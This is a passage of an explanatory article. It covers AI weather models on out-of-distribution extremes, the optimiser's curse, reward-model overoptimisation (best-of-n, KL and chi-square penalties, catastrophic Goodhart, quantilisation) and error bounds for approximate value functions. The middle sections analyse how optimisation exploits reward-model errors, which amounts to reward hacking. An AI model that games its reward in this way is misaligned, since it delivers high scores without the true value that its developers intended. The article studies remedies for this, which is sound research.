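The mathematics shows what can go wrong outside the region, but trained networks might still learn patterns that hold there. Weather forecasting is a good test of this because networks now compete with physical simulations, and new records keep falling outside the range of past observations.

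Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested this by removing strong storms from the training data. They used FourCastNet, a neural network that predicts the state of the global atmosphere a few hours ahead and then repeats the step. The data came from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model. They prepared five training sets from the years 1979–2015:

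- the full data
- the data without tropical cyclones of Categories 3 to 5, which they identified by a central pressure below 988 hectopascals (hPa)
- the data without a random 25% of other samples, to check whether the smaller amount of data matters
- two sets without strong cyclones in only one ocean basin, the western Pacific or the North Atlantic

They trained five networks on each set and tested them on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018–2023, whose pressure fell below 970 hPa. Lower pressure means a stronger storm. The networks whose training data included strong cyclones forecast the intensification fairly well, though they tended to underestimate it. Removing a random quarter of the data made little difference.

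The networks trained without strong cyclones failed to predict them. The storms they forecast stopped intensifying soon after the pressure reached 988 hPa and barely went below 980. If a storm was already stronger than any in training when the forecast began, they predicted that it would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, almost every forecast from the networks trained on the full data fell below 970 hPa. Every forecast from the networks trained without strong cyclones stayed above 980 hPa for five days, so an emergency planner relying on them would have prepared for a moderate storm.

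The networks trained without strong cyclones were about as accurate as the others on global weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of strong cyclones, so the usual measures of quality did not show a problem.

The networks trained without strong cyclones from only one basin did much better there, and many of their forecasts fell well below 970 hPa. They had evidently learned from storms in the other basin. All the training sets also contained pressures below 988 hPa outside the tropics, but these did not help. Sun and colleagues attribute this to physical differences, since storms outside the tropics draw their energy from a different source and combine wind and pressure differently. Whether an input is familiar therefore depends on whether the network has seen similar combinations of variables, and the range of a single variable is a poor guide to this.

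A second experiment supports this reading. In April 2024 a storm brought 60 millimetres of rain to the area around Dubai in 12 hours, almost twice the local maximum of 33 in the training data. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports that two AI models, GraphCast and AIFS, predicted more than 50 millimetres five days ahead. A third, FuXi, predicted the storm but with less rain than the training maximum.

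The training data contained many storms of the same type elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere with at least as much rain. In their 2026 study, Sun and colleagues conclude that the models learned from these storms, a process they call translocation, and find no evidence that the models extrapolated from weaker ones. The evidence is less direct than in the cyclone experiment. Retraining these models from scratch without the similar storms would have cost too much, so they instead examined which parts of the globe influence a forecast for Dubai and further trained the models on modified data.

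### The dispute over record-breaking weather

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, found the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind for each location and calendar month in the ERA5 data for 1979–2017. In 2020, heat broke these records 162,751 times, cold 32,991 times and wind 53,345 times, counting each location and time separately.

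Across all weather conditions, the AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi were mostly more accurate than HRES, the high-resolution physical model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. For record-breaking weather, HRES was more accurate at almost all lead times, and the AI models predicted too few records. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if their forecasts had a soft upper limit. A sigmoid network that levels off at the old record would show the same pattern.

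Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* that this comparison is unfair. A model trained on squared error learns to predict the mean of the possible outcomes, while HRES simulates one possible outcome. Suppose 36°C and 42°C are equally likely and the record is 40°C. A model that predicts the mean, 39°C, never forecasts a record, while a single simulation does so half the time.

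This explains why the AI models predict too few records, but not fully why their errors are larger. On days that reach 42°C, a forecast of the mean, 39°C, is wrong by 3 degrees, for a mean squared error of 9. A simulation that gives 36°C or 42°C at random is wrong by 6 degrees or by 0, for a mean squared error of 18. The smaller error of HRES on records therefore suggests that it had another advantage, such as its finer grid, or that the AI models were biased. Such a bias might be correctable. Wessel and colleagues cite two 2026 studies in which AI forecasts, after statistical correction, contained more information about extremes than physical forecasts.

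To avoid the problem, they compared ensembles, which are sets of forecasts that represent the range of possible outcomes. They tested two AI ensembles, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, against the European Centre's physical ensemble, with and without a standard statistical correction, on heat over land in 2022. The table shows the results for record heat. The first column of results compares the accuracy of the probabilities predicted three days ahead, measured by the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a record, 0 for none).

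| Forecast | Improvement in Brier score over the physical ensemble | Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble | Observed records divided by predicted records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical ensemble | – | 39–45% | 1.48 |
| Physical ensemble, corrected | 14% | 9–16% | 0.72 |
| WeatherGen | 21% | 11–21% | 0.94–0.96 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% | About 0.97 |

The physical ensemble predicted too few records, and the corrected one too many. The AI ensembles predicted about the right number.

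The ranking partly depends on which data one treats as the truth. The table uses the European Centre's own estimate of the weather at the start of each HRES forecast. It contains 795,818 heat records for 2022 and ERA5 contains 622,799, but only 317,268 appear in both. Against ERA5, the AI ensembles lost most of their advantage, and the physical ensemble gave better probabilities of records at some lead times. Against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, the AI ensembles again did better, improving the Brier score by 7% and 10% three days ahead. About half of the station records were still hotter than every forecast in the AI ensembles, compared with 62–63% for the physical ensemble.

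The two studies are compatible. Zhang and colleagues tested single forecasts. They expected probabilistic models to have similar trouble, since these learn from the same historical data, and Physics World reports that they are now testing such models. Wessel and colleagues show that the AI ensembles did no worse than the physical one for heat in one year. Their results do not rule out a limit to extrapolation, and they studied neither wind nor rain. Most local heat records may also resemble hotter weather elsewhere, as the Dubai storm resembled storms in other regions. If so, predicting those records well would not show that a model can predict weather more extreme than any in its training data.

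### Better tracks and stronger training data

Results for cyclones depend on what the user needs to know. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) evaluated ensembles on 178 cyclones, and could compare tracks for 41 storms from 2025. For about 90% of those 41, FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, gave a higher probability density to the storm's actual position than the physical ensemble did. FGN also placed the areas of strongest wind more accurately.

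But FGN and GenCast, the model behind WeatherGen, both predicted peak winds that were too weak, while the physical ensemble's were closer to the reference data. Both AI models were trained first on ERA5, which underestimates cyclone winds, and then on more detailed data, which did not remove the bias. The better tracks would help someone choose which towns to evacuate, but the weak winds could mislead someone deciding whether a sea wall would hold. Chalumeau and colleagues also selected storms that had formed, so their results do not show how often the models produce false alarms.

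Better training data may reduce the bias. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* presents WeatherNext Cyclones, a model trained on a database of historical cyclones as well as global weather data. For cyclones from 2023 to 2025, its forecasts of track, intensity and size were on average as accurate as those leading operational models made at least a day later.

The model is also fast enough to produce ensembles of up to 1,000 forecasts. If an outcome has a probability of 1 in 500, an ensemble of 50 has about a 90% chance of missing it, and an ensemble of 1,000 has about a 14% chance. A larger ensemble helps only if the model gives such outcomes roughly the right probability.

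Historical data cannot cover storms stronger than any on record. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding simulated extremes to the training data. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) generate such storms by starting from a real one and using gradient descent through a weather model to find small changes to the initial conditions that make it extreme. From Hurricane Fiona of 2022, which moved north over the Atlantic, they produced a storm with a track like that of Hurricane Sandy, which struck the American East Coast in 2012. The simulated storm's central pressure was more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. Training on such storms would extend the region the data cover, but the new examples would be only as realistic as the weather model that produced them.

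## What happens when a learned payoff function is itself maximised?

Someone who picks the action with the highest learned payoff tends to pick one whose payoff the formula overestimates. An error in the formula can therefore make an action more likely to be chosen, whereas it does not change the probability of an external event such as a storm. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect for ordinary business decisions. The effect becomes stronger when a computer searches through thousands of options.

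### The optimiser's curse

Suppose a company estimates the profit of several possible wind farm sites and picks the site with the highest estimate. Every site would in fact break even, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 million euros. The highest estimate will then be too high by an average of 0.85 million euros with three sites, 1.54 million with 10, and 3.24 million with 1,000.

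The highest of N independent estimates is larger on average than a typical one, even if the errors aren't normal. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) gives a short proof. If F(x) is the probability that one estimate is at most x, the probability that all N are at most x is F(x)^N. This is smaller than F(x) unless F(x) is 0 or 1, so the highest estimate is more likely to exceed x than a single estimate is.

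The curse weakens only slowly as the options' true values move further apart. In a correction to their article, Smith and Winkler (2007) consider three options with evenly spaced true values and errors that again have a standard deviation of 1. With a spacing of 1, the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time and still overestimates the chosen option's value by 0.54 on average. The original article gave 0.22 for this overestimate because of a mistake in the simulation.

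Overestimating the winner can cause a decision loss when the company compares it with an option it has estimated more accurately. If all the sites are worth 0, the company loses nothing by choosing one over another. But suppose it could instead extend an existing wind farm for a certain profit of 1 million. The highest of 10 estimates exceeds 1 million 82% of the time, and each time the company gives up the certain profit for a site worth nothing.

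The standard remedy is to move each estimate towards the average before comparing them. Suppose true profits also vary between sites, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 million. Half of the variance in the estimates then comes from real differences, so the best guess for a site's true profit is half its estimate. With 10 sites, the site with the highest estimate has an average estimate of 2.18 million and an average true profit of 1.09 million. This correction requires the company to know how much true profits vary. If all estimates are equally noisy, it leaves their ranking unchanged, so it helps only when comparing a site with options outside the list.

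*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) applies the same formula to language models that propose changes to themselves and keep the one that tests best. The bias grows when most proposals are harmful. Suppose a change lowers performance by 1 point and the test has normal noise with a standard deviation of 1 point. The change passes only if the noise exceeds 1 point. When it passes, its measured effect is too high by 1.53 points on average, so it looks like an improvement of about half a point.

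### From average error to loss

A reward model's errors are usually not fresh noise. The same output gets the same wrong score every time, and the search determines how often such outputs come up. Let P be the distribution of outputs on which someone measured the error e, and let Q be the distribution of outputs after optimisation. The mean absolute error under Q equals the mean under P of |e| times the density ratio Q/P. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the mean of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-square values, so

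E_Q|e| ≤ √(E_P[e²]) · √(1 + χ²(Q‖P)).

The chi-square divergence χ²(Q‖P) is the mean under P of the squared density ratio, minus 1. It is 0 if Q and P are the same and grows quickly as Q concentrates on outputs that are rare under P.

For example, suppose a reward model is wrong by 1 on one output in 10,000 and correct on all others. Its root-mean-square error is 0.01. If optimisation produces only the faulty outputs, the density ratio on them and 1 + χ² are both 10,000. The bound on the mean error is then 0.01 · √10,000 = 1, which equals the actual mean error.

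Best-of-n selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of n outputs, limits the density ratio. An output can be selected only if it is among the n draws, so its probability rises at most n-fold. The mean absolute error therefore also rises at most n-fold, and an error of 0.01 can become at most 0.64 at n = 64. If the reward model overrates one output in 10,000 by 100 and scores the rest correctly, best-of-64 has a mean error of 0.638, close to this limit.

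The bound is tighter when the root-mean-square error is small. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) note that the output chosen by best-of-n selection has score quantile u with density n·u^(n−1). This gives 1 + χ² = n²/(2n − 1), or about n/2. The mean error after selection is at most the square root of this quantity times the root-mean-square error before selection, which is a factor of 5.7 at n = 64.

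The decision loss compares the selected outputs with those from an ideal distribution Q\*, so errors on both matter, as in the proof of the 2ε bound. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* proves that in the worst case, any method that relies on the reward model loses at least a quarter of the root-mean-square error times √(1 + χ²(Q\*‖P)). This worst-case loss is large if the original language model P rarely produces the best outputs, because few of the error measurements then cover those outputs.

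Best-of-n selection can do worse than this limit. Its guarantee has one term that shrinks like 1/n, because more draws are more likely to include a good output, and another that grows like √n times the root-mean-square error. Even with the best n, the loss can be proportional to the error to the power 2/3. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.001 then gives a loss of 0.01, compared with 0.001 at the limit. If no output is much more likely under Q\* than under P, best-of-n selection with the right n comes close to the limit.

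### Why the tail of the errors matters

These are worst-case bounds. Whether more optimisation actually hurts depends on which errors produce very high scores. Suppose half of all outputs are good (payoff 1) and half are bad (payoff 0), and the score is the payoff plus an error. The table shows the probability that an output with a given score is good.

| Distribution of errors | Score 2 | Score 5 | Score 10 | Score 100 |
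|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 82% | 99% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| Laplace, with exponential tails of scale 1 | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Student's t with 3 degrees of freedom (heavy-tailed) | 75% | 68% | 60% | 51% |
| Normal, standard deviation 1 for good outputs and 2 for bad ones | 67% | 1.5% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |

With normal errors, an error of 10 is so much rarer than an error of 9 that a score of 10 almost certainly belongs to a good output. With heavy-tailed errors, errors of 9 and 10 are almost equally rare, so the score is weak evidence about the payoff. In the last row, nearly all the extreme scores come from bad outputs because their scores vary more.

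Gui and colleagues prove that, for bounded payoffs, best-of-n selection approaches the best possible payoff as n grows if the errors are normal and independent of the payoff, levels off if they are Laplace, and returns to the average payoff of a random output if they are heavy-tailed. In simulations with up to 512 draws, the selected output's payoff first rose and then fell for t-distributed errors with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom. With 30 degrees of freedom it did not fall, although the theory predicts that it would at larger n.

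El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also find that the tail of the error determines whether too much optimisation is useless or harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that the error is independent of the goal, and report that in their framework, dependence does not change the nature of the effect if the goal and the error both have light tails. This cannot hold for every kind of dependence, because in the last row of the table both tails are light and heavy optimisation still selects only bad outputs.

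### Training with a KL penalty

Developers also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a language model directly to raise the score of a reward model learned from human judgements. To keep the language model's output distribution Q close to its starting distribution P, where the reward model is more reliable, they usually maximise the mean score minus β·KL(Q‖P). The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the mean under Q of the logarithm of the density ratio Q/P, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

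*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines whether this penalty protects against errors in the reward model. The proxy reward, which is the score that training maximises, is U = V + X, where V is the true utility and X is the error.

If U is heavy-tailed under P, some distribution Q has an arbitrarily high mean reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from P (*Theorem 1*). The proof raises the probability of a reward above t to c/t, for a constant c. This adds at least about c to the mean, however large t is, while the KL divergence falls towards 0 as t grows.

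If U exceeds t with probability t^(−3) and c is 10, the mean reward rises by about 15 in every row of the table.

| Threshold t | Probability of a higher reward before | Probability after | KL divergence | χ² divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 1% | 0.15 | 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 10⁻¹² | 0.1% | 0.02 | 1 million |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 100 million |

The KL divergence misses the change because it depends on the logarithm of the density ratio, while the χ² divergence depends on its square.

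*Theorem 2* shows that for light-tailed distributions, a limit on the KL divergence also limits the mean, and the gain in the mean shrinks to 0 as the divergence does. For example, if rewards follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, raising the mean by 15 requires a KL divergence of at least 12.2.

*Theorem 3* extends the first result to language models, which generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Because the reward depends only on the finished text, some way of choosing tokens produces the required distribution over texts.

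Together, these theorems imply what Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. If the true utility is light-tailed but errors make the proxy reward heavy-tailed, a model can gain arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence. By Theorem 2, its true utility then barely changes. The name refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

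Theorem 4 covers the favourable case, in which the true utility V and the error X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit. The true utility of the optimal policy then grows without limit as β approaches 0. This policy multiplies the probability of each output by a factor proportional to exp(U/β), or exp(V/β) · exp(X/β). Because V and X are independent, weighting by exp(X/β) does not change the distribution of V, so V rises as it would without error.

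Theorems 5 and 6 concern a simpler kind of optimisation, which has no KL penalty and accepts only outputs whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. They again assume that the true utility V and the error X are independent. As the threshold rises, mean true utility returns to its starting value if X has a sufficiently heavier tail than V. It grows without limit if V is unbounded and the tail of X falls faster than any exponential.

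The catastrophic result shows that bad policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training with a fixed β is more likely to raise both the reward and the KL divergence, which could allow true utility to grow. They are more pessimistic about training that fixes the KL divergence. Once the proxy reward is large, making such a model's rare faulty outputs more extreme raises that reward more than improving its ordinary outputs does.

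### Measurements on reward models

To investigate whether real reward models have heavy-tailed errors, Kwa and colleagues measured the scores of two open reward models, a Pythia-based model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts from the chat model Llama 7B-chat.

Pythia's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on the generated texts looked roughly normal, and so light-tailed. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. Random samples rarely reach the extreme tail, so Kwa and colleagues also searched for token sequences that Starling scored highly. If 1% of outputs had been the best sequence they found, the mean reward would have risen by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13.35. Catastrophic Goodhart would require a far larger gain at a far smaller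 divergence.

The evidence has limits, most of which the paper states:

- Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but do not prove them.
- The search covered a tiny share of possible texts, so a stronger one might find much higher scores.
- The favourable theorems assume that errors are independent of true utility, which Kwa and colleagues think is false in practice.

Kwa and colleagues cite experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) in which more optimisation lowered true utility, although light-tailed, independent errors should prevent this. They suspect this happened because outputs with large errors also tend to have low utility.

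Gui and colleagues looked for such declines directly. In one test, the language model Qwen2.5-7B wrote 256 answers to each problem in two sets of maths problems, and four reward models scored them. When the reward models saw both question and answer, accuracy showed no statistically clear decline as n grew. When they saw only the answer, accuracy declined for one of the four on one problem set. It peaked at n = 4 instead of n = 64, and at n = 256 it was 6 percentage points below that peak.

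In a second test, with public data on several tasks, failures in the tail were again rare, and all occurred in code generation. But these data contain only 32 answers per question. Gui and colleagues prove that a flaw confined to the top 1 in 10,000 scores changes the mean payoff at n = 64 by at most 0.64% of the payoff range. At n = 10,000, the change can be 63%. A good result in a small pool therefore does not show that a much larger search is safe.

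### With a uniform bound

If the reward model's error is at most ε for every possible output, its mean error is at most ε under every distribution Q, however large the density ratio. By the 2ε bound, the output with the highest score is at most 2ε worse than the best output. With ε = 0.05, the loss is at most 0.1 after any amount of optimisation. A mean absolute error of 0.05 does not guarantee this. For payoffs between 0 and 1, the n-fold bound on the mean error reaches 1 at n = 20, where it no longer excludes any possible error.

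Best-of-n selection returns an output whose true payoff is within 2ε of the best among the n drawn, though the best possible output may not be among them. The same bound holds for KL-penalised training, where the chosen policy's true expected payoff minus the KL penalty is within 2ε of the highest value any policy achieves.

As in the restaurant example, underestimating an option adds to the loss only if that option is the best one. A reward model that underestimates every other output can still lead to a good choice.

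A single nonsensical text whose score is far too high violates the bound, and as with the hidden spikes discussed earlier, no sample of ordinary texts can rule one out. If all we know is that scores and true payoffs both lie between 0 and 1, we can guarantee only ε = 1, which is useless.

### Remedies and their costs

Without a small uniform error bound, one can limit how much optimisation raises the probability of rare outputs. Suppose a language model gives good answers 10% of the time, a flawed answer one time in 10,000, and ordinary answers otherwise. The reward model correctly scores ordinary answers at 0.5 and good ones at 0.8, but it gives the flawed answer, whose true payoff is 0, a score of 1.

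| Method | How many times likelier the flawed answer becomes | Share of flawed answers | Mean true payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 1 | 0.01% | 0.53 |
| Best of 50 | 50 | 0.5% | 0.79 |
| Best of 10,000 | About 6,300 | 63% | 0.29 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.06 | About 260 | 2.6% | 0.76 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.02 | About 9,600 | 96% | 0.03 |
| χ² penalty, β = 0.02 | 20 | 0.2% | 0.80 |
| Random choice from the top 5% of scores | 20 | 0.2% | 0.80 |

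The simplest remedy is to keep n, the number of sampled outputs, small. Gui and colleagues use half of a task's data to estimate whether the highest-scoring outputs are worse than average. If they are, they choose a limit on n and check it on the other half. The estimate reliably predicted where a limit would help, but no better than the reward model's overall ranking accuracy did. The method needs answers that someone has already checked for true quality.

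Capping the score bounds the reward, so extreme errors no longer stand out. In the earlier example with t-distributed errors, suppose every score above 2 counts as 2 and ties are broken at random. As the number of draws grows, the winner's chance of being good then approaches about 74% instead of falling back to 50%. With normal errors, the same cap limits that chance to about 87%, whereas it could approach 100% without the cap.

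A cap can also remove information that matters. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a share-trading program. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, so if the reward is capped in both directions, the program has no incentive to take very large gains or losses into account.

**Pessimistic estimates** subtract a bound on the error from each score, as with the half-closed storm-surge barrier. The loss then depends only on the uncertainty about the best output. Such bounds are rarely available for language models. One substitute is to train several reward models and distrust outputs on which they disagree, but this multiplies the computation needed for scoring and misses errors that all the models share. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) instead combines several reward models with calibrated weights, and reports less exploitation of reward errors on maths problems and questions about images.

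Pessimism also gives up gains when the high scores are correct. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) therefore uses the shape of the upper tail of scores to set the degree of pessimism. This needs no verified answers, unlike the check by Gui and colleagues, but the scores alone do not show whether the highest-scoring outputs are good.

Since the possible mean error grows with the χ² divergence, one can penalise that divergence directly. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* maximises the mean score minus β/2 times χ²(Q‖P). The solution multiplies the probability of each output by (û − λ)/β, or by 0 if this is negative, where λ is chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1. This multiplier grows linearly with the score, while under a KL penalty it grows exponentially. For scores between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the multiplier is at most about 10 with a χ² penalty but can reach the order of e^10, or about 22,000,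 with a KL penalty.

With a suitable β, the method's loss is within a constant factor of the smallest that any method can guarantee, and drawing more samples does not make the method perform worse than its guarantee. But the right β depends on the size of the reward model's error and on how often the original model produces good outputs, and both are usually unknown. The method also fails if β is too small. In the example, with β = 0.00002, it selects only the flawed answer.

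The paper tested the method on answers that the language model Phi-3-Mini gave to school maths problems. The table shows the change in accuracy relative to a single random answer.

| Reward model | Parameters | Best of 8,192 | χ² penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| ArmoRM | 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

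The penalty helped most with the weakest reward model and made little difference with the stronger ones. The comparison favours the penalty somewhat, because the researchers chose the best β but fixed n at 8,192. A smaller n might have avoided much of the damage with OASST.

In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) study training penalties based on Rényi divergences, one of which equals log(1 + χ²). They prove that limiting such a divergence also limits the proxy reward, even for a class of heavy-tailed rewards for which a KL limit fails. The table for Theorem 1 shows why, since the χ² divergence rises as the KL divergence falls. In their experiments with artificial heavy tails and deliberate attacks on the reward model, these penalties kept proxy and true rewards more closely aligned than a KL penalty did.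 Limiting the proxy reward does not, however, guarantee that true utility improves.

Quantilisation picks an output at random from the top-scoring part of a trusted distribution, say the top 5%, instead of taking the highest-scoring output. No output becomes more than 20 times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution, so the mean absolute error and the expected harm from rare outputs each rise at most 20-fold. If one output in a million causes a loss of 1,000, the expected loss from such outputs is 0.001 before selection and at most 0.02 after it.

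This guarantee holds even if we don't know where the reward model is wrong. However, the method rarely finds an output that is exceptional even within the top 5%. The method also relies on the original distribution being safe. If 5% of the original outputs are disastrous and the reward model scores them highest, choosing from the top 5% always produces a disastrous output.

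## How do errors add up over a sequence of decisions?

The 2ε bound covers a single choice, but many choices also determine which options remain later. A value function V\*(x) accounts for this by giving the expected total payoff from state x onwards if every choice is the best one. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 multiplies a payoff t steps ahead by γ^t, so a payoff of 1 at every step is worth 1/(1 − γ) in total.

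### A small mistake at every step

V\* is usually unknown, so people train a network V̂ to approximate it. They then act greedily, which means that in each state they choose the action with the highest sum of immediate payoff and γ times the mean of V̂ over the possible next states. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, prove that if V̂ is within ε of V\* in every state, acting greedily loses at most 2γε/(1 − γ) compared with acting optimally. The proof extends the argument for a single decision:

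1. Let L be the largest loss from any starting state, and let z be the state where it occurs.
2. At z, the learned score of each action is within γε of its true score. The greedy action is therefore at most 2γε worse than the best one, if all later choices are optimal.
3. The later choices are greedy too. They add a loss of at most L, which counts as γL because it begins one step later.
4. So L ≤ 2γε + γL, and therefore L ≤ 2γε/(1 − γ).

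The table shows the bound for ε = 0.01.

| Discount factor γ | Total value of a payoff of 1 per step | Largest loss if ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.18 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1.98 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 19.98 |

If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the loss in each row is at most about 2% of the highest possible value. But when the highest possible value is 1,000, an error of 0.01 means V̂ is accurate to one part in 100,000. If V̂ were accurate only to within 1% of that value, ε would be 10 and the bound would be 19,980, about 20 times the largest possible loss.

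A simple example attains the bound. A company owns a shop that loses 19,800 euros a month and can close it at any time at no cost. The best choice is to close immediately, so the true value is 0 whether the shop is open or closed. Let γ = 0.99, and suppose V̂ overrates the open shop by ε = 10,000 euros and underrates the closed one by the same amount. Staying open for another month then scores −19,800 + 0.99 · 10,000 = −9,900, and closing scores 0.99 · (−10,000) = −9,900. The same tie recurs every month the shop is open. If the company always breaks it by staying open, the discounted loss is 19,800/0.01 = 1.98 million euros, exactly 2γε/(1 − γ). If the shop lost slightly less each month, staying open would be the greedy choice without a tie.

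The company cannot calculate this bound in advance, because finding ε requires knowing V\*. Singh and Yee credit this point to Williams and Baird, whose *Tight Performance Bounds on Greedy Policies Based on Imperfect Value Functions* (1994) concerns the same problem. The company can calculate the Bellman residual, which is the difference between V̂(x) and the score of the best action at x. If the residual is at most δ in every state, then ε is at most δ/(1 − γ). For δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this gives ε ≤ 1 and a loss of at most 198. A direct argument gives a better bound on the loss, 2δ/(1 − γ), which is 2 here. But both bounds require a small residual in every state, so a large residual in a state the company hasn't checked can still invalidate them.

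*The Loss from Imperfect Value Functions in Expectation-Based and Minimax-Based Tasks* extends the analysis to tasks where an action's value depends on its worst outcome instead of its mean outcome. The proof above still works because, if V̂ is within ε of V\* in every state, its lowest value over the possible next states is also within ε of the true lowest value.

A small discounted loss can hide a serious failure. Singh and Yee give the example of a task where the only aim is to reach a goal, and a low γ can make never reaching it look almost as good as reaching it. Discounting also shrinks the loss from distant disasters. With γ = 0.9, a flood that causes 10 million euros of damage 100 steps from now adds only about 270 euros to the loss.

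### Average error and the states that decisions lead to

Approximate value iteration, like most training methods, reduces an average error. It starts with some V̂, calculates the best action's score at a sample of states, fits a new V̂ to these scores and repeats. If every fit has a uniform error of at most ε, then in the long run the errors from successive fits add up to at most ε/(1 − γ), and the loss from acting greedily is at most 2γε/(1 − γ)². This bound is 198 for ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99.

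Munos (2007), in *Performance Bounds in Lp norm for Approximate Value Iteration*, derives a version for average errors. If each fit has a mean absolute error of at most ε under the training distribution, the mean loss over starting states is eventually at most

2γ · C · ε/(1 − γ)².

The new factor C, the concentrability coefficient, is a weighted average of density ratios, one for each number of steps m. Each is the largest ratio, over all states and choices of actions, of a state's probability after m steps to its probability in the training data. With γ = 0.99, the weights are largest at around m = 100.

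Suppose there are N states, equally common in the training data and as starting points:

- If every action leads to a completely random state, C is 1.
- If the states form a ring and every action moves one place clockwise, C is also 1, because the states always remain equally likely.
- If some rule for choosing actions sends every state straight to the same one, C is N. With a million states, errors in that one state could determine the whole loss, though they count for only a millionth of the average error.

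Munos also works through a chain of N states. Each action moves one place left or right with probability 0.9 and otherwise does nothing. The two end states give a reward of 1 per step forever, and all other states give 0. A straight line is used to approximate the value function. With a million states, the line with the smallest mean absolute error is 0 everywhere. Its mean error is two in a million because it misses only the rewards at the two ends.

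For γ = 0.99, C is at most about 180 however long the chain is, so the mean loss is at most about 7. The uniform-error bound is useless here because even the line with the smallest maximum error is off by 1/2 at the ends, which gives a bound of 9,900 when no state is worth more than 100.

As with the storm-surge barrier, the average loss can be small even when a few losses are large. A value function that is 0 everywhere makes all actions look equally good, so a greedy rule may always move away from the nearest end. This loses 98.9 from a state next to an end, but only about 0.018 on average from a random start, because most states are too far from the ends for the payoffs there to matter much.

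Munos also bounds the loss from every starting state. This second bound uses a coefficient that compares the probability of each single step with the training distribution. In the chain, the coefficient is a million because each end always leads back to itself, and the bound rises to 39,600.

Szepesvari and Munos, in *Finite Time Bounds for Sampling Based Fitted Value Iteration*, call it "both unrealistic and unnecessary" to demand uniform accuracy over all states. The chain supports this view if the mean loss is what matters and C is small. But the mean is the wrong measure for a user who may start next to an end of the chain.

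Later work weakens the condition. *Error Propagation for Approximate Policy and Value Iteration* (Farahmand, Szepesvári and Munos, 2010) shows that the loss depends on the mean of a squared density ratio rather than its maximum, so a high ratio in a few rarely visited states matters less. Another approach changes the training distribution. *TD(0) Leads to Better Policies than Approximate Value Iteration* (Van Roy) finds benefits in weighting each state by how often the resulting policy (the rule that assigns an action to each state) visits it in the long run.

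### When a good approximation exists but is hard to find

The discussion so far assumes that an accurate V̂ is already known. An agent that learns by trial and error has to discover which approximation is accurate, and this can take a very large number of trials even when a good one exists.

Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, study agents that describe each state-action pair by d features and predict its value as a weighted sum of them. The agent knows the features but not the right weights. Du and colleagues prove that finding a near-optimal policy can take a number of trials that grows exponentially with the number of steps in the task, H, even if some weights predict each policy's values to within a uniform error on the order of √(H/d). For 25 steps, 10,000 features and a total payoff between 0 and 1,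 that error is 0.05, ignoring constants.

The problem remains hard even when we know in advance where each action leads, because the unknown payoffs alone are enough to make it hard. The same is true when a weighted sum of the features identifies the best action perfectly, with a clear margin.

*Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL with a Generative Model* (Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz, 2019) reduces the difficulty to a single decision. Suppose one of 268,000 slot machines pays 1 and the others pay 0. One can give each machine a unit vector of 10,000 features so that any two vectors are almost perpendicular, with an inner product between −0.1 and 0.1. If the winning machine's feature vector is used as the weights, the predicted payoff is 1 for that machine and between −0.1 and 0.1 for every other.

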